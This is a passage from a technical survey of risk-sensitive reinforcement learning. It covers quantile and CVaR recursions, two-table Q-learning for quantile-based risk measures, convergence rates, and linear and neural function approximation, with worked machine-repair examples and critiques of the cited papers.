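A quantile limits how often the return may fall short of a value. To secure at least $z$, the probability of a return below $z$ must be no more than $\alpha$. The decision-maker can divide this allowance among the next states:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_y\Big\{\min_{s'}\mathrm{VaR}_{y(s')}(X\mid s')\ :\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,y(s')\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

Here $y(s')$ is the permitted probability of falling short after reaching $s'$. If it equals 1, the minimum ignores that state, because any shortfall there is permitted. The decision-maker maximises over both the policy and the division of the allowance across next states, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. The maximisation over policies can also move inside the minimum over next states, because the decision-maker can choose the best continuation in each state without affecting the others.

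*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) builds a backward recursion on this formula. For each state and action, the algorithm sets every next state's level to 0, then repeatedly raises the level of the state with the lowest quantile until the allowance is used up. Continuing up to an allowance of 1 gives the best quantile at every $\alpha$ in one pass. After good early rewards, the level usually falls and the policy becomes more cautious.

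With $S$ states, $A$ actions and whole-number rewards of at most $R$, each value function is a step function with at most about $RT$ steps, roughly the number of possible totals. Li and colleagues give a running time of order $AST\cdot\max(RT,S)$. This looks too low when an action can lead to many states, because the algorithm may have to go through the steps of $S$ value functions for each state and action. The work would then be about $S^2AT\cdot RT$, the same as for the budget recursion. When the rewards produce too many totals, Li and colleagues suggest storing the function at a fixed number of levels, such as 10,000.

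### Strict and weak inequality

Li and colleagues made an error in the formula above. Their objective is the lower quantile, which is VaR as defined earlier, but Hau and colleagues show that the recursion with "$\le\alpha$" computes the upper quantile, the largest $z$ with $\Pr(X<z)\le\alpha$. The two quantiles can differ when $\Pr(X\le x)=\alpha$ for some return $x$.

This happens in the coin example at $\alpha=0.5$. Always playing safe returns 3 or 8 with equal probability, so its lower median is 3 and its upper median is 8. Under the weak inequality, the decision-maker can ignore the coin result of 0, because its probability exactly equals the allowance of one half. The recursion then gives a value of 8 and can return the always-safe policy as optimal.

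For the lower quantile, the division must satisfy $\sum p(s')\,y(s')<\alpha$, so it can no longer ignore half of the outcomes. Levels of 0.6 after a 0 and 0.3 after a 5 give a sum of 0.45, and reaching 8 now requires the gamble after a 0. The resulting policy is the one found earlier with a budget.

Li and colleagues also extend their recursion to a measure they call CVaR. But when applied to rewards, this measure averages the best outcomes, those above a quantile, so the extension does not solve the problem for the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes.

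### A chain of states and a treatment decision

Li and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a problem in which a player moves along a chain of states and collects a reward that depends on the player's position. At each step the player stays or moves to a random neighbour. The computing time grew with the square of the horizon and in proportion to the number of states.

They also compared the best value at each quantile with the returns of the policy that maximises the mean. In one random chain, the two differed noticeably only at the lowest quantiles. In another, the mean-maximising policy did much worse at every quantile below the median. A comparison like this can show whether a risk-sensitive policy is worth using. However, each point on the curve of best values may need a different policy, so the curve should not be read as the distribution of a single policy's returns.

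The second test concerned when women with HIV in the United States should start antiretroviral therapy, which protects the immune system but raises the risk of heart disease. The state consists of the patient's age, the time since treatment began and her CD4 cell count, a measure of immune strength. Every six months the patient starts treatment or waits, and the reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years.

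Patients who maximise the 20% quantile start treatment later than those who maximise the 80% quantile. For example, at age 60 with a CD4 count of 200, a risk-averse patient waits and a less risk-averse one starts. The choice was unstable near the boundary between waiting and starting, which would make the policy awkward to use as medical advice.

### Learning quantiles from samples

Dividing the allowance requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, remove this requirement by drawing the next risk level at random. Let $Q_t(s,y,a)$ be the best VaR at level $y$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

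$$Q_t(s,y,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_y\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_b Q_{t+1}(s',U,b)\Big],$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $s'$. This works because evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random level produces a draw from the corresponding distribution.

In the coin example, the best total after a 0 is 3 at risk levels below one half and 8 above. After a 5, it is 8 below one half and 13 above. Pooling the two gives 3, 8, 8 and 13, each with probability ¼, and the median is 8, the correct value. No policy has this distribution, because its mean is 8 and the best possible mean is 6.5. But for each of its quantiles, some policy achieves it.

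To follow the policy, the decision-maker subtracts the reward from the current value, divides by $\gamma$, and finds the smallest level in the next state whose value is at least the result. In the coin example, the decision-maker moves to level 0.5 and gambles after a reward of 0, but moves to level 0 and takes the safe payment after a reward of 5. This calculation is the same as the budget update, so for VaR the risk level and the budget both represent the remaining target.

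The learning rule resembles ordinary Q-learning, but each sample moves the estimate by an amount that depends on the level $y$. In its simplest form, a sample above the estimate raises it by $\eta y$, and a sample below it lowers it by $\eta(1-y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. At $y=0.25$, upward steps are a third the size of downward ones, so the estimate settles where a quarter of the samples lie below it. Each observed transition gives one sample for each stored level in the next state, and the update averages them.

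With discrete rewards, a range of values can satisfy the definition of a quantile, and the estimates might drift within that range. Hau and colleagues therefore use a slightly smoothed rule with a unique solution. They prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 under step-size conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning, even without discounting. The limit solves the smoothed recursion on a grid of levels, so it approximates the best VaR but may not equal it.

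They tested the underlying recursion, with 4,096 levels, on seven small problems with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the 25% quantile of the return over 10,000 simulated runs. Its third column shows the best result among five alternatives, including nested VaR, the mean and the CVaR method of Chow and colleagues.

| Problem | VaR recursion | Best alternative | Nested VaR | Mean |
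|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Cliff walking | −9.11 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.98 | 202.49 | 234.60 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Population | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 |

The recursion does best in five problems and ties in two. Its lead over the best alternative is about 4% or less, except in gambler's ruin. Nested VaR does very badly in some problems, as expected, since it optimises a different objective. Rounding the levels down and up gives lower and upper bounds on the best quantile. For the second inventory problem these are 967.60 and 970.08, so using the grid loses little accuracy there.

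A separate experiment used 256 levels to test learning from samples. As the number of samples grew, the learned values approached those computed from the known probabilities, and the policies from the two methods performed about equally well. This held even without the smoothing that the convergence proof requires.

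## How can a table of nested risk values be learned from samples?

The recursion for nested risk runs on the original states, so it doesn't need the grid of risk levels that Q-learning for the VaR of the whole return needs in every state. Without the transition probabilities, a learning algorithm has to estimate one risk value for each state, action and time step. Jiang and Powell do this with Dynamic-QBRM ADP (QBRM stands for quantile-based risk measure), which keeps a table of quantiles beside the table of values.

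### Quantile-based risk measures

Jiang and Powell define a quantile-based risk measure as the expectation of a function of a random return and finitely many of its quantiles:

$$\rho(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X,q_1,\dots,q_m)\big],\qquad q_i=\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_i}(X).$$

The function $\Phi$ must make $\rho$ monotone, and $\rho$ must shift and scale with the return. Several familiar risk measures need only one quantile $q$.

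| Measure | Φ(X, q) |
|---|---|
| VaR | $q$ |
| CVaR | $q-(q-X)^+/\alpha$ |
| Halfway between VaR and CVaR | $q-(q-X)^+/(2\alpha)$ |
| Mean and CVaR, with weight $w$ on CVaR | $(1-w)X+w\,[\,q-(q-X)^+/\alpha\,]$ |

The halfway measure is a compromise for people in finance and insurance who find CVaR too conservative. The entropic measure is outside the class because it does not scale with the return.

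### Why one table is not enough

Ordinary Q-learning works because a single sample of the reward plus the next step's value is an unbiased estimate of its mean, but CVaR has no such one-sample estimate. When the workshop owner runs a good machine with two steps to go, the reward plus the next step's value is again 20 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. Its CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 16. The CVaR of a single sample is the sample itself, so one-sample estimates average 19.2, which is the mean.

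Small batches reduce the error but don't eliminate it. With five samples, the worst fifth is the single lowest sample, which averages 16.7 across batches. With ten samples, the worst two average 16.3. Both figures are too high because many batches contain too few bad outcomes.

Changing the update rule does not help either. A one-table rule moves an estimate $m$ by an amount that depends on $m$ and the new sample, and the estimate settles where the average movement is zero. The earlier examples, a certain payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, both have a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha=0.2$, so a correct rule would settle at 5 for each. The average movement at 5 would then also be zero for an equal mixture of the two, so the rule would settle at 5 there too, although the mixture's CVaR is 3.75. Therefore, no rule of this kind can learn CVaR for every distribution.

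When the quantile $q$ is known, the expression for CVaR in the table is an ordinary expectation, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it.

### Two linked updates

The quantile table holds a threshold $u_t(s,a)$ for each state, action and step, and the value table holds $Q_t(s,a)$. Jiang and Powell assume a known rule gives the reward and next state from the current state, the action and a random input, such as a price or a demand. The input's distribution can be unknown, as long as the learner can sample or observe inputs.

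At each visit to a pair $(s,a)$, the learner takes two independent draws. Each gives a sample of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$Y=r+\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

Call the samples $Y$ and $Y'$. The updates for CVaR, translated from costs to rewards, are

$$u_t(s,a)\leftarrow u_t(s,a)+\beta\Big(1-\tfrac1\alpha\mathbf{1}\{Y\le u_t(s,a)\}\Big),$$

$$Q_t(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q_t(s,a)+\eta\Big[u_t(s,a)-\tfrac1\alpha\big(u_t(s,a)-Y'\big)^+\Big].$$

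The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. Both updates use the old threshold. After each update, the algorithm moves any result outside a preset interval to the nearest endpoint.

The threshold update is the simplest rule from Q-learning for VaR, up to a constant factor, and it converges to the quantile. A risk measure that uses several quantiles needs a threshold table for each, and $\Phi$ replaces the bracket in the value update.

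For the good machine, suppose the current threshold is 18, the current value is 15, $\beta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$. In the first draw the machine stays good, so $Y=20$ and the threshold rises to 18.5. In the second draw it wears, so $Y'=12$. The bracket is $18-6/0.2=-12$, and the new value is

$$0.9\times15+0.1\times(-12)=12.3.$$

The bracket lies far below any possible return because the formula multiplies the shortfall by five. If the machine had stayed good in the second draw as well, the bracket would have been 18 and the new value 15.3. If it had worn in the first draw, the threshold would have fallen by 2, to 16.

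Each iteration of the algorithm steps forward through the whole horizon and updates one state-action pair at each time step. After each update, the algorithm usually moves to the next state and picks the action with the best current value, but it sometimes jumps to a pair chosen uniformly from the whole table. These jumps require a simulator that can start from any state.

### Sampling noise and unfinished estimates

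The estimates contain two kinds of error. Sampling noise comes from using random samples and averages out over many visits. Approximation error, as Jiang and Powell call it, comes from using $Q_{t+1}$ before it is correct, and more visits to the current step do not remove it.

In the machine example, suppose the estimated value of a good machine at the last step is 7 instead of 10. The samples are then 17 and 12 instead of 20 and 12, so the threshold approaches 17 and the value approaches 14.5. The correct figures are 20 and 16.

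An error in the next step's values can also affect the threshold abruptly. One sample in ten falls at or below 18 with the correct values, but every sample does with the wrong ones. If the distribution is continuous and its distribution function has slope at most $L$, an error of $\delta$ in the next step's values changes this probability by at most $L\delta$. The resulting bias in the average threshold movement is at most $\beta L\delta/\alpha$, so it shrinks as the next step's values improve.

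This allows a convergence proof that works backwards from the last time step. Nothing follows that step, so it has only sampling noise. Its thresholds converge, and then its values do. The approximation error one step earlier therefore vanishes, and the same argument applies there. The algorithm itself updates all time steps in every iteration.

### Convergence and its rate

Jiang and Powell prove that the value table converges to the correct nested values with probability 1 under these main conditions:

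- In every iteration, each pair has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of a visit at each time step.
- The step sizes for each pair meet the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning.
- Rewards have finite second moments, $\Phi$ changes at a bounded rate, and the preset intervals contain the correct thresholds and values.
- The reward plus the next step's correct value has a strictly increasing distribution function with bounded slope.

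The last condition rules out the machine as described, because its returns take only a few values. Adding an independent, normally distributed fuel bill at each step would satisfy it. In general, the next state's value has only finitely many possibilities, so the continuous randomness has to come from the reward. Jiang and Powell list shortest-path problems with random travel costs and some kinds of energy trading as suitable cases.

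They also prove a rate. After $n$ iterations, the expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Q^n-Q^*\rVert^2\big]\le \frac{k}{n}$$

for some constant $k$, where $Q^*$ is the correct table. The same form of bound holds for the thresholds. The typical error therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many iterations.

The rate holds only if the distribution's density stays above some positive number $l$ throughout the interval allowed for the threshold. Where there is little probability, moving the threshold hardly changes the share of samples below it, so on average the updates move it only slowly towards the quantile. The interval must contain the unknown quantile but no region of zero probability, and Jiang and Powell admit that this is generally hard to check. Their proof also uses step sizes of $2/(\varepsilon n)$ for values and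 $2\alpha/(\varepsilon l\,n)$ for thresholds, but $l$ is rarely known in advance.

The constant $k$ can be very large. For CVaR, each additional time step multiplies the constant in the proof by at least $4(1+1/\alpha)^2/\varepsilon^2$. With two states, two actions and $\alpha=0.2$, $\varepsilon$ is at most ¼, so the factor is at least 2,304. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the $1/n$ rate alone gives little indication of how many iterations a long horizon needs.

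### Why values settle after thresholds

The thresholds and values have the same $1/n$ rate, but the values usually take longer to settle. The error in each depends on its own past error and on the next step's values, but a value's error also depends on the current threshold. The table gives the average value target for a good machine at several fixed thresholds, using the correct values for the last step.

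| Threshold | Average target |
|---|---|
| 15 | 13.5 |
| 18 | 15 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 25 | −4 |

The value moves toward the wrong number until the threshold approaches 20. A threshold that is too high does much more damage than one that is too low. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, attribute this to the form of the target. When a sample falls below the threshold and $\alpha=0.2$, the target is $5Y'-4u$, so each unit of error in the threshold becomes four units in the target. When the threshold is close to the correct quantile of a continuous distribution, the effects of samples above and below it nearly cancel, so small errors do little harm on average.

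### What sampling leaves unchanged

Each update needs two draws and a maximum over the next actions, however many next states are possible. The exact recursion would have to consider every possible next state. But both tables still have an entry for every state, action and time step.

In the workshop with 20 machines, sampling means that an update no longer requires a sum over up to a million next states. But each step still has about a trillion state-action pairs, so the two tables together need about two trillion entries per step, and the learner must visit every pair many times. Jiang and Powell accordingly describe their basic method as limited to smaller problems.

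### Estimating the risk in an inner loop

Huang and Haskell (2018), in *Stochastic approximation for risk-aware Markov decision processes*, adapt the idea to discounted problems with an infinite horizon. Their algorithm, risk-aware Q-learning, has two loops. The inner loop holds the value table fixed and uses several samples to improve the thresholds, and the outer loop then updates the values.

It covers risk measures that, for rewards, have the form

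$$\rho(X)=\max_y\min_z\ \mathbb{E}\big[G(X,y,z)\big],$$

where $y$ and $z$ are auxiliary numbers or vectors and $G$ is concave in $y$ and convex in $z$. CVaR needs only $y$, which is its threshold. The mean minus a multiple of the average shortfall below the mean needs both. The class also includes optimised certainty equivalents, but not VaR, since the theory requires risk measures that never penalise diversification.

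Huang and Haskell state that the values converge with probability 1 for an inner loop of any fixed length. This seems too strong. Their inner step sizes restart from the same number in every outer round, so with a fixed length the thresholds never stop moving. In the machine example, with an inner loop of one step and $\beta=0.5$, the threshold keeps rising by 0.5 or falling by 2. The average target is about 15, and the value settles there instead of at 16. To remove this error, the inner loop has to get longer or its steps have to shrink from round to round.

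They also give a convergence rate. With outer step sizes $n^{-k}$ and $k$ between ½ and 1, the number of outer rounds needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}\Big)^{1/k}+\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{1/(1-k)},$$

which resembles the known bound for ordinary Q-learning. In the December 2019 version, however, the bound assumes $K_GK_S<1-\gamma$. The constant $K_G$ limits how much the expected score $\mathbb{E}[G]$ can change when the threshold moves by one unit. The constant $K_S$ limits the threshold's error to $K_S$ times the resulting loss of score. If the threshold is off by $\delta$, the loss is at most $K_G\delta$, so $\delta\le K_SK_G\delta$. The product is therefore at least 1 unless the best threshold never changes, and the assumption fails. Huang and Haskell also write that Jiang and Powell derive no explicit rate, but the finite-horizon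 theorem above contains one.

Wu and colleagues keep this method's CVaR target but change the training schedule. They shrink the threshold steps as a state-action pair receives more outer updates, which addresses the persistent movement. They also pull each threshold towards the sampled returns during the first 5% of training. For the first 60% of training, they choose the least-visited action in each state, and after that they mostly choose the best one.

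They tested the schedule on daily Bitcoin trading with 20 random seeds and a budget of 856,000 sampled transitions. The average amount by which entries of the value table violated the CVaR recursion fell from 1.22 to 0.19. In a later test period, the learned policy earned 23.6% after transaction costs with 9.6% volatility, while buying and holding earned 35.4% with 47.9% volatility. The trading result covers one asset in one period, so it is weaker evidence than the improvement in the table.

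### Objectives that need only one table

A single table is enough if the risk value itself solves an equation between expectations. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use measures whose value $m$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f(X-m)]=0$ for an increasing function $f$. Their update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,f\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

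With $f(x)=x$, this is ordinary Q-learning. To make the learner cautious, $f$ can multiply negative errors by 1.6 and positive ones by 0.4. If the current value of running the good machine is 15 and $\eta=0.1$, a sample of 20 raises the value to 15.2, while a sample of 12 lowers it to 14.52. Over many visits with shrinking step sizes, the value settles at about 17.5, between the CVaR of 16 and the mean of 19.2.

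Shen and colleagues prove that the rule converges with probability 1 if the slope of $f$ stays between two positive numbers. The exponential function breaks this condition, so they truncate it. A quantile would need a step function, which also breaks the condition, and the mixture example above rules out CVaR altogether. They aimed partly to model people, and in an investment game with 30 players, the rule explained the players' choices much better than ordinary Q-learning did.

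*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives a more recent method for exponential utility, using a discounted formulation that Evan Porteus introduced in 1975, for which stationary policies are enough. The paper proves convergence with probability 1 for a two-speed version of Q-learning and gives finite-time rates when samples are independent.

CVaR also fits in one table if the threshold becomes part of the action. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, describe a learner who picks both an action $a$ and a threshold $u$. The value of the pair is

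$$Q_t\big(s,(a,u)\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[u-\tfrac1\alpha\big(u-r-V_{t+1}(s')\big)^+\Big],$$

and $V_t(s)$ is its maximum over $a$ and $u$. One transition now gives an unbiased sample for each threshold, provided that $V_{t+1}$ is correct. For the good machine, thresholds of 12, 18 and 20 have values of 12, 15 and 16, so the maximum is the CVaR. The cost is a larger table. With 100 possible thresholds it has 100 times as many entries, and a coarse grid may miss the right one.

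Ruszczyński and Zhang prefer to change the objective. They take a small batch of $N$ next states, apply a risk measure to the batch, and define the risk as the average result over all possible batches. Each batch therefore gives an unbiased sample of the new measure, even though it would give a biased estimate of CVaR. If the measure is the worst value in a batch of two, running the good machine is worth $0.81\times20+0.19\times12=18.48$. The new measure is coherent if the original one is, and the batch size determines how risk-averse the objective is. However, someone who needs CVaR, such as the average of the worst 5%, cannot simply substitute the new measure.

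### Other routes from samples to risk

The size of the quantile table depends on the objective. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of a single period's cost after the system has run for a long time. This needs one quantile for the whole system instead of one for each pair. They learn it from a single run, together with a value table and a gradually changing policy. The quantile shifts whenever the policy does. They prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and only if learning comes close enough to that policy late in the run.

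Another option is to estimate the transition probabilities from the samples and then run the risk recursion on the estimates. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a prior distribution over the probabilities. On two test problems, its method converged faster than ordinary Q-learning when the objective was the mean, and faster than an existing method for nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$. The method needs no step sizes, but each update again sums over the possible next states.

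## What can be done when there are too many states for a table?

Sampling leaves the value table as large as before, but a fitted function can replace it. In the workshop with 20 machines, the owner describes each state $s$ by a few features $\varphi_1(s),\dots,\varphi_d(s)$ and approximates its value by a weighted sum:

$$\hat V(s)=\theta_1\varphi_1(s)+\dots+\theta_d\varphi_d(s).$$

If the features are a constant 1 and the number $n$ of worn machines, the fit might be $200-8n$. These two weights assign values to a million states, including states the owner has never seen. But any two states with the same number of worn machines get the same value, even if the most valuable machine is worn in only one of them. The risk recursion also uses the fitted values as inputs, so an error in one round affects the next.

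### Fitted value iteration

Yu, Haskell and Xu (2017), in *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes*, give a method for nested coherent risk measures in discounted problems. It needs a simulator that can start from any state. Each round begins with the current function $\hat V_k$ and has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ states from a chosen distribution $\mu$.
2. For each of these states and each action, simulate $m$ next states and compute the risk of their $\hat V_k$ values. For CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ with $m=100$, this is the average of the ten lowest. Discount it, add the reward, and keep the result for the best action.
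3. Fit a new function $\hat V_{k+1}$ to the $n$ results, for example by least squares.

A coherent risk measure never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. If $\hat V_k$ is within $e_k$ of the correct values in every state, an exact update would therefore be within $\gamma e_k$. Simulation and fitting add a further error of at most $\epsilon$, so

$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k+\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_K\le\gamma^K e_0+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

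More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. With $\gamma=0.95$, an error of 0.1 per round can build up to 2.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for functions that are constant on each cell of a fine partition of the state space. They allow half of $\epsilon$ for simulation and half for fitting. Their smoothness assumption is too strong as written, because it permits only one adversarial distribution for each state and action, so the only risk measure it allows is the mean. The argument still works under the weaker assumption that each permitted distribution in one state has a close counterpart in neighbouring states. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this version does little to reduce the size of the problem.

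Their second bound allows other functions, including polynomials and neural networks, and measures an average error instead of the largest one. For a least-squares fit it reads

$$\lVert V^*-V^{\pi_K}\rVert\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C}\,D+\epsilon',$$

where $V^{\pi_K}$ is the nested value of the policy after $K$ rounds. The term $D$ is the largest error that remains when the best available function approximates an exact update. More samples and rounds reduce $\epsilon'$, but only a richer class of functions reduces $D$. The factor in front of $\sqrt C\,D$ is 7.5 at $\gamma=0.6$ and 760 at $\gamma=0.95$.

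The constant $C$ is large if the adversary can steer the process towards states that are rarely sampled under $\mu$. For CVaR, Yu and colleagues set it to $1/\alpha$. This leaves out the ordinary transitions, which may already give some states much more probability than $\mu$ does. In their experiment, the probability density just after a repair is about 16 times the sampling density, so at $\alpha=0.1$ the limit on $C$ should be about 158 instead of 10.

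The simulation step needs many more samples when the risk measure focuses on rare outcomes. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the estimated CVaR for one state and action must be within 0.1 of the truth with probability 95%. Yu and colleagues' bound guarantees this accuracy with about 15,000 sampled next states at $\alpha=0.5$ and about 915,000 at $\alpha=0.05$. Far fewer may be enough, but the number given by the bound grows roughly as $1/\alpha^2$.

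In the experiment, a machine's wear is a single continuous variable. At each step the owner keeps or repairs the machine, and a kept machine breaks permanently with probability 0.2. The method fits a polynomial of degree four, using 100 sampled states, 100 next states for each action and 30 rounds. An owner who maximises the mean keeps the machine until its wear exceeds 5.3. This threshold falls to 3.0 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.8 at $\alpha=0.3$. At $\alpha=0.2$ and below, the owner always repairs, because the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes after keeping the machine consists entirely of breakdowns. Constant repair makes the average cost very high.

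However, the thresholds do not match the stated costs. A broken machine costs 120 at every later step, a discounted total of 300 with $\gamma=0.6$, while repairing at every step costs only 75 in total. Even when minimizing expected cost, keeping the machine is then better only if its wear is below 0.75, so the experiment may have used a milder penalty. The experiment also does not test how well the method scales, because a fine grid could solve the same problem.

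### Temporal-difference learning with linear features

Temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights a little after each step of a single simulated run. Köse and Ruszczyński (2021), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures*, use it to evaluate a fixed policy under nested risk. The weights should satisfy the projected equation

$$\hat V=\Pi\big(r+\gamma\rho(\hat V)\big).$$

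The expression in brackets is usually not a weighted sum of the features, so the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the weighted sum that has the smallest mean squared difference from it. The mean weights each state $s$ by $q(s)$, the long-run share of time that the process is in $s$ under the policy.

The risk recursion shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, but the projection can enlarge it again. The projection never enlarges the mean squared error, so Köse and Ruszczyński examine what the recursion does to that. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which the risk measure can raise a transition probability. If the values change from $V$ to $W$, the risk in state $s$ changes by a weighted average of the differences $W(s')-V(s')$, and no weight exceeds $c\,P(s'\mid s)$. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares,

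$$\sum_s q(s)\big[\rho_s(W)-\rho_s(V)\big]^2\le c\sum_s q(s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\big[W(s')-V(s')\big]^2=c\sum_{s'}q(s')\big[W(s')-V(s')\big]^2.$$

The last step holds because a transition leaves the long-run shares unchanged. The recursion therefore multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most $\gamma\sqrt c$, and the projected equation has exactly one solution if $\gamma\sqrt c<1$. For CVaR, $c=1/\alpha$, so the condition is $\gamma<\sqrt\alpha$.

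| Risk measure | c | Discount factor must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 2 | 0.71 |
| Worst of two sampled next states | 2 | 0.71 |
| Half mean, half CVaR of worst 5% | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 0.22 |

With a discount factor of 0.22, a reward two steps away counts for less than 5% of its amount, so the guarantee is of little use for the CVaR of rare outcomes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the condition is not met. Köse and Ruszczyński note that an earlier analysis of robust MDPs needed the stricter condition $\gamma c<1$, which for CVaR means $\gamma<\alpha$. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) had already fitted linear features to a projected equation of this kind.

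After each step, the learner updates every weight by

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j+\eta\,\big[\,r+\gamma\hat\rho-\hat V(s)\,\big]\,\varphi_j(s),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of the risk of the next state's value. Suppose the fit is $200-8n$, five machines are worn, the reward is 50 and $\gamma=0.6$. The risk measure is again the worst value in a batch of two. One sampled batch has four and seven worn machines, with values of 168 and 144. The target is $50+0.6\times144=136.4$, which is 23.6 below the current estimate of 160. With $\eta=0.01$, the fit becomes about $199.8-9.2n$. This single observation lowers the estimate for five worn machines from 160 to about 154, and for ten worn machines from 120 to about 108.

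The estimate $\hat\rho$ must be unbiased, which is why the objective averages over small batches. Köse and Ruszczyński prove convergence with probability 1 for suitable step sizes if the estimate is unbiased, $\gamma\sqrt c<1$, and the weights stay bounded. They also analyse a version that spreads each correction over the features of earlier states, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how far back the correction reaches. This version needs $\gamma c<1$, and under risk aversion it converges to the solution of a different equation.

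Köse and Ruszczyński's main experiment has 200 vehicles at 50 locations and random transport demand. The state is the number of vehicles at each location. They put the number of states at $10^{427}$, but their formula gives about $10^{52}$. The approximate value function needs only 50 weights, one for each location, and a small linear program chooses the vehicle movements at every step.

One experiment compared a risk-averse learner with one that maximised the mean, using three discount factors and three values of $\lambda$. In many of the nine cases, the risk-averse learner earned a higher average profit over 20,000 steps. Only the case with a discount factor of 0.6 and $\lambda=0$ satisfies the conditions on discounting. The convergence theorem does not apply even to that case, because the policy changed during learning and the step size stayed constant.

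The risk-averse learner's higher average profit reflects the poor linear fit more than the merits of risk aversion. Köse and Ruszczyński could compare the fit with a full table on a smaller problem, with 12 vehicles and three locations, because it has only 91 states. The fit was crude for both objectives, and its mean squared error was about twice as large for the mean as for the risk-averse objective. Compared with a policy that ignored the future, the policy based on the fit for the mean did worse and the risk-averse policy did slightly better.

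### Learning which actions to take

Ruszczyński and Zhang use linear features to learn a policy over a finite horizon. After each episode, their algorithm refits the weights for every step by regression on all past transitions. It also adds a bonus to actions whose features are rare in the data, so that it tries them. The main assumption is that the risk after any state and action is a weighted average of $d$ unknown risk measures, with the known features as weights. A full table satisfies this assumption with one feature for each state-action pair, and the method is useful when far fewer features are enough.

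They bound the regret, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over $K$ episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than

$$d^{3/2}\,T\,N^{T-1}\sqrt K,$$

where $N\ge2$ is the batch size. The number of states does not appear, but the horizon $T$ is now an exponent. Over eight steps, $N^{T-1}$ is 128 for batches of two and 16,384 for batches of four.

This growth comes from the factor $c$ in the temporal-difference condition, since a batch measure can multiply a probability by up to $N$ at every step. Ruszczyński and Zhang show that a smaller $c$ can replace $N$ in the bound. For batch CVaR, $c$ is at most the smaller of $N$ and $1/\alpha$. They also cite a lower bound for the entropic measure showing that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general.

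In one test, eight jobs arrive one at a time and the learner assigns each to one of eight workers of differing ability. When the reward for each assignment is fixed, linear features represent the nested values exactly, so a poor fit cannot explain the result. The risk-averse policy lowered the standard deviation of the total reward by about 4%, from 0.608 to 0.585, and the mean by 0.7%, from 2.449 to 2.432. In a four-step investment problem with crude features, the risk-averse learner sometimes achieved both a lower standard deviation and a higher mean. With eight steps, its lower standard deviation again came with a lower mean.

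### Neural networks

A neural network can replace the weighted sum in these methods, but the guarantees become weaker. Yu and colleagues' second bound covers networks only if each fit finds the best network for the data, which ordinary gradient-based training does not ensure.

Ruszczyński and Yang (2023) extend the projected equation to nonlinear functions in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*. They hold the current values fixed, fit a new function to the resulting targets and repeat. The procedure converges under the same condition, $\gamma\sqrt c<1$, if the set of available functions is closed and convex. Networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex set, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually requires a larger network. They apply the method to an underwater robot that must visit several points and report its observations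 from selected locations.

Estimating the risk is a separate difficulty. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a recent function-approximation method that works for coherent risk measures in general but needs extensive extra simulation at every state-action pair to estimate the risk accurately. Köse and Ruszczyński note that a 2017 method by Shirli Di-Castro Shashua and Shie Mannor, which combines deep Q-learning with robust dynamic programming, has no convergence proof.

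### Building the value function from linear cuts

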